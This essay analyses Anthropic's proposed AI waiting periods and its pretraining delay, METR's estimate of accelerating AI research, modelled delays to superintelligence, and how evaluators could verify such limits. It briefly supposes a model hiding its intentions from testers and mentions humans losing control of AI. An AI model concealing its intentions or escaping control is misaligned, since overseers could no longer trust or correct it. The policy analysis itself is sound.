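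His September plan had three steps. Developers would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

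In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would let a government agency block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. The speed limit is the waiting period, and it is the only principle for which he specified a number of days.

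### Where the three numbers came from

| Limit | Length | What it stops | What ends it | Reason given for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | The calendar, unless an agency extends the wait | None |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | The same, with safety work exempt | The calendar | A "first small step" |
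| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks | The start of training on the next model | Anthropic's own judgement that it has made enough progress | Time for security and alignment, with no published schedule |

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passages that introduce both waiting periods. Amodei wrote that the legal wait should be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and offered no calculation. He called the 14-day wait an experiment. The Straits Times reports his explanation that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. A delay of seven or thirty days would also do this, so the explanation does not account for the choice of 14.

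Anthropic waits 14 days but calls for a law requiring at least 60. Competition explains the difference, since a law would make rivals wait too, while a company that waits alone loses ground to them with each extra day. There is no technical reason for the difference, because Anthropic's models need no less study than other companies' models.

There is a plausible technical case for 60 to 90 days, although Amodei didn't make it in that passage. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos in February missed problems that appeared only in long sessions of real use. METR's study of Anthropic's research, the closest recent example of a thorough outside investigation, took 78 days. METR was studying how fast the company was progressing, though, so a safety test of a single model might take more or less time.

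Others had been suggesting similar periods. On November 11, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a wait of 10 days at first, which might rise to 90. She thought longer waits might be needed because some problems take time to appear, such as those involving swarms of agents, memory or very long tasks. She also quoted a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would allow AI research to use only models trained at least nine months earlier. These proposals respond to the same danger with very different waits, so the danger doesn't determine how long the wait should be.

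The six-week delay is harder to assess because Anthropic hasn't published the original plan for the training run. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Staff clearly did a lot of work, but the count isn't a measure of how serious the issues were or how many remain. The delay will continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January. It therefore has a minimum length but ends only when a condition is met, and Anthropic hasn't published that condition in a form that outsiders could test.

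### How fast Anthropic was progressing

The best outside evidence for a speed limit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models, at least on well-defined tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

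The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share.

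To find the effect of AI alone, one can treat the causes of the speed-up as factors that multiply, and give AI 80 per cent of the exponent:

speed-up due to AI = (total speed-up)^0.8

A total of 2 gives about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes from METR's report. At the ends of METR's range, the same formula gives 1.2, where AI is a useful research tool, and 2.4, where it is responsible for most of the company's progress.

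The index may exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also understate future progress if AI does more of the research. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the following year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees.

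Outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

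METR's finding is a technical reason to act before the next models arrive. A separate assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It didn't calculate how long a company should wait. If progress has doubled in speed, 60 days now bring as much progress as 120 days used to, so a fixed wait holds back more progress than it did before. But faster research at the company doesn't mean that people can examine a model twice as fast.

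### What a waiting period would delay

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, which calculates how research speeds up as AI does more of it. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

Both results are small because the researchers don't stop working. During the wait they keep using the best model that has already completed its own waiting period, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. A simplified formula shows the immediate loss:

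time lost on one model = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

Suppose, for illustration, that the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company would do as much research as in 54 days with the new one, so it would lose six days. If the new model instead made research twice as fast as the old one does, the company would lose 30 days.

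A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because every important new model has to wait, and each late improvement also delays the work that follows. The unreleased models METR examined finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At that rate, a 60-day wait would often leave Anthropic's researchers using a model one or two versions behind the newest, while a 14-day wait would usually end before the next model was ready.

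Dividing the delay by the waiting period gives the time gained for each day waited:

60-day wait: 126 ÷ 60 = 2.1 days

14-day wait: 37 ÷ 14 = 2.6 days

If the ratio of 2.1 held for longer waits, an extra year of delay would require a waiting period of about 174 days (365 ÷ 2.1), nearly twice the upper end of Amodei's range. A 90-day wait would add about six months. But the ratio declined as the wait increased from 14 to 60 days, so 174 may be too low. Each day of waiting after the fourteenth added only about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate continued beyond 60 days, an extra year would require a wait of about 184 days.

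In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's results for earlier milestones. The last column of the table adds Gould and Bostock's figures.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
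| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same project's modelling, so the agreement is little evidence that either is right.

### Weaknesses of the model

The AI Futures model made a bad forecast less than three months before METR's report. Even its most aggressive version put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November at under 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, so the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to their new forecasts. The delays in the table are also medians of wide ranges, so a figure such as 126 days is far less precise than it looks.

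Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He called these assumptions generous, and I agree, because Congress hadn't begun to consider such a law by the end of November and Trump could veto one. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

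The starting date matters because the milestones may be close. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's estimate, the model's median date for a fully automated AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. A law that took effect in late 2027 might therefore come too late to delay this milestone, or early enough to slow much of the progress towards it.

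A wait may also do more good than the estimated delays to superintelligence suggest. The agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the wait substantially. People would also learn something during each wait, a benefit that the estimates don't include. If testers discovered on day 40 that a model was hiding its intentions, the wait would have been worthwhile even if it barely slowed AI progress.

Unless the agency acted, the wait would end after 60 days regardless of the testers' findings, so evaluators could face the same deadline pressure as American drug reviewers.

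### What six weeks cost and what they gained

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low.

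Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing a race to release products and Lifland was measuring research. A model that starts training six weeks late may reach customers six weeks late, but Anthropic's scientists can improve their methods during the delay and use those improvements in the training run. The delay could therefore be a commercial sacrifice, and so a costly signal, while hardly slowing AI.

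Competition was close. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* on November 19 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general measure of capability and was slightly behind on another. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But outsiders don't know what Anthropic did with the chips it had reserved for pretraining. If it used them to serve customers or run other research for those six weeks, it gave up less than the length of the delay suggests.

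Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, so the delay's effect on the pace of AI isn't the best test of whether it worked. The technical reason for securing the weights before training is strong, because a company can't recall a stolen copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps its weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this weakness before they train more powerful models.

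### The prospectus, the election and the stock market listing

The delay was public five weeks before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, found it in the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share sale on October 26. Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It mentioned the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

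| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR begins its study of Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay on slowing down |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus discloses the training delay |
| November 3 | Midterm elections |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay |

Anthropic had decided on the delay by October 26, before the election result and the publication of METR's report, so neither can have caused it. Anthropic did have its own data on the acceleration by then, though, and METR was already working inside the company. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay was real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

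The listing could also have affected the decision by giving Anthropic a commercial reason to improve its security. Investors were about to buy $81 billion of shares in a company whose most valuable property was a set of files that a thief could copy. The commercial and safety reasons both led to the same delay, and the available evidence can't show which mattered more.

The election explains more about the essay's timing. Amodei was proposing legislation, and November 30 fell between a Democratic victory and the first meeting of the new Congress. He had made the basic argument in September, before the election, but a detailed proposal was more useful once voters had elected a Congress that might pass it. OpenAI's essay on the same day may also have affected the timing, though there is no public evidence that the companies coordinated.

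The newsletter Tech Trenches interprets the timing of Anthropic's 2026 warnings as a sales technique, because they kept coming close to a product launch or a financing event. It concedes that it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic launches products so often. If a company has ten launches or financing events a year (an invented figure) and "close" means within ten days either way, those periods could cover 210 days. More than half of randomly chosen dates would then fall close to a launch or financing event.

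### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on November 30, to $98.85. They had sold for $83 at the listing and dipped below that the previous week. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing could take the rise as proof that the essay worked.

One day's trading can't show that. An 8 per cent rise to $98.85 means the shares had closed at about $91.50 the day before, so they had already recovered from their low before the essay appeared. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

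The newsletter still concludes that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. But the prospectus disclosed the delay in October, so investors could have accounted for the cost before the shares began trading. A better test would be how investors reacted when they first learned of the delay, but the shares weren't on the market then.

### Whether anyone can check the limits

Tech Trenches' stronger criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay or the 14-day wait. Only Anthropic knows the original November date, and it will decide when its security is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. That distinction is hard to draw because, for example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and the next one more capable. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust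 self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

McCandlish's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun working with. He thinks an evaluator could judge whether a piece of research is safety work. METR's study shows that outsiders with enough access can discover important things, since it estimated AI's effect on research, which nobody could have done from public data. McCandlish noted that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, but he cited it to show why they are useful.

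The study also shows that an evaluator may know the truth but be unable to demonstrate it if the company can remove its evidence. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected its findings. That would be enough for the 14-day wait if evaluators could see which research jobs used a new model and say publicly whether Anthropic had kept its promise. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei didn't say that anyone would check the records of those jobs.

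annawang's proposal solves part of the problem. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights of a model, and the waiting period would start from that moment. If the developer later used different weights, the code wouldn't match. The company would find it hard to pretend that a model was older than it was, although the auditor would still need computer logs to make sure nobody had used it early.

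### Critics who want a longer delay

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether, calculated how much time the 14-day wait would gain. He assumed six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control, and no progress at all during each wait:

6 generations × 14 days = 84 days

He considered this an offer of less than three months, and it left him almost speechless. His assumption about progress favours Anthropic, since research would in fact continue with older models. Gould and Bostock arrived at 37 days, less than half his figure.

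His method gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 for a 90-day wait, or about a year to a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei wanted in September. The proposal would come close to his goal if a waiting period stopped all research that improves AI capabilities, but it only stops research that uses the newest model. There is no evidence that he derived the figures this way.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He believes a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Anthropic replies, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause, that a company that falls behind leaves the frontier to less careful rivals. This argument is weaker for a waiting period than for a full stop, because the company keeps working during the wait and loses much less ground. Even so, if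 Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait that only Anthropic observed would set it back about four months by the time superintelligence arrives, which could be longer than its lead over OpenAI.

Amodei also hopes to influence competitors by example. He wrote that when Anthropic adopts a practice that attracts good recruits, other companies become interested in it. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had taken on evaluators by mid-November, although Mowshowitz called them only "somewhat" embedded. Mowshowitz also objected more broadly that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, and that doing so pushes everyone to go faster.

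The AI Futures Project welcomed the proposed law but wanted a longer wait. Its nine-month version would gain about 19 months if the ratio of 2.1 still held. The group also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would also slow work with old models, which the waiting period does not affect. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he would start with a pause as soon as possible.

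### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that rules for frontier developers let the largest ones write the law and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). David Sacks makes a similar charge of regulatory capture, and Tech Trenches also thinks the costs would be hardest on smaller companies trying to reach the frontier.

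This worry is reasonable for testing and evaluators, which cost money. A waiting period delays the use of new models, and the leading developer has the most to lose from that delay. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a company that was still catching up could use its new models immediately. If it caught up, it would face the same wait as everyone else.

Critics have a better argument about Anthropic's lobbying. Sacks had claimed that the company's requests to legislators differed from what Amodei wrote. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, first reported by Politico on October 16, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also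 have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

In his essay six weeks later, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed an unacceptable risk, and states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its position, since one of its policy staff said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part about state laws. It may also ask for less in private than in public because it thinks less can pass. The essay did not name a bill or sponsor for the waiting period, so legislators have no bill text that shows which version Anthropic will support.

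Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei did ask for a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June came in a letter without details, which shows why a company would want such a process. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while risk assessment is so undeveloped.

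### The lead over China

The most common argument against an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, which sits awkwardly with his hope of gaining a year or two. Whether the lead would survive depends on how much a slowdown would also slow China:

remaining lead = present lead − time the US loses + time China loses

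ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined the last term, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The true gap is probably larger, perhaps by two months, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

Chinese developers would be further behind if they couldn't train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use methods and data that American companies have already paid to develop. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation recovers about six and a half of them. The evidence behind that estimate is scarce, but the remaining gap is close to the one Epoch AI observed.

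Suppose a 60-day waiting period delays American developers by 126 days, or about four months. If China were unaffected, a seven-month American lead would shrink to about three months. If China lost half as much time as the United States (a share made up for illustration), about five months would remain. These results fit ChinaTalk's conclusion that restrictions on American companies' research would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If the delay were a year instead, China would have to lose at least five months for the United States not to fall behind.

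Whether a delay preserves the American lead depends on what it restricts. ChinaTalk expects delays in public release to preserve the lead, or even widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. Amodei's waiting period restricts only research, so a developer could sell a new model on the first day of the wait. A Chinese competitor could then start learning from the model's answers while American researchers were still forbidden to use it. Separately, Anthropic has voluntarily paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

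Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

Amodei also supports three bills in Congress meant to protect the American lead over China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. It is probably large enough for a 60-day wait. Lifland doesn't think it is large enough for the years of delay he believes are needed, so he would use an American pause to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If the talks failed,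 he would let development resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.
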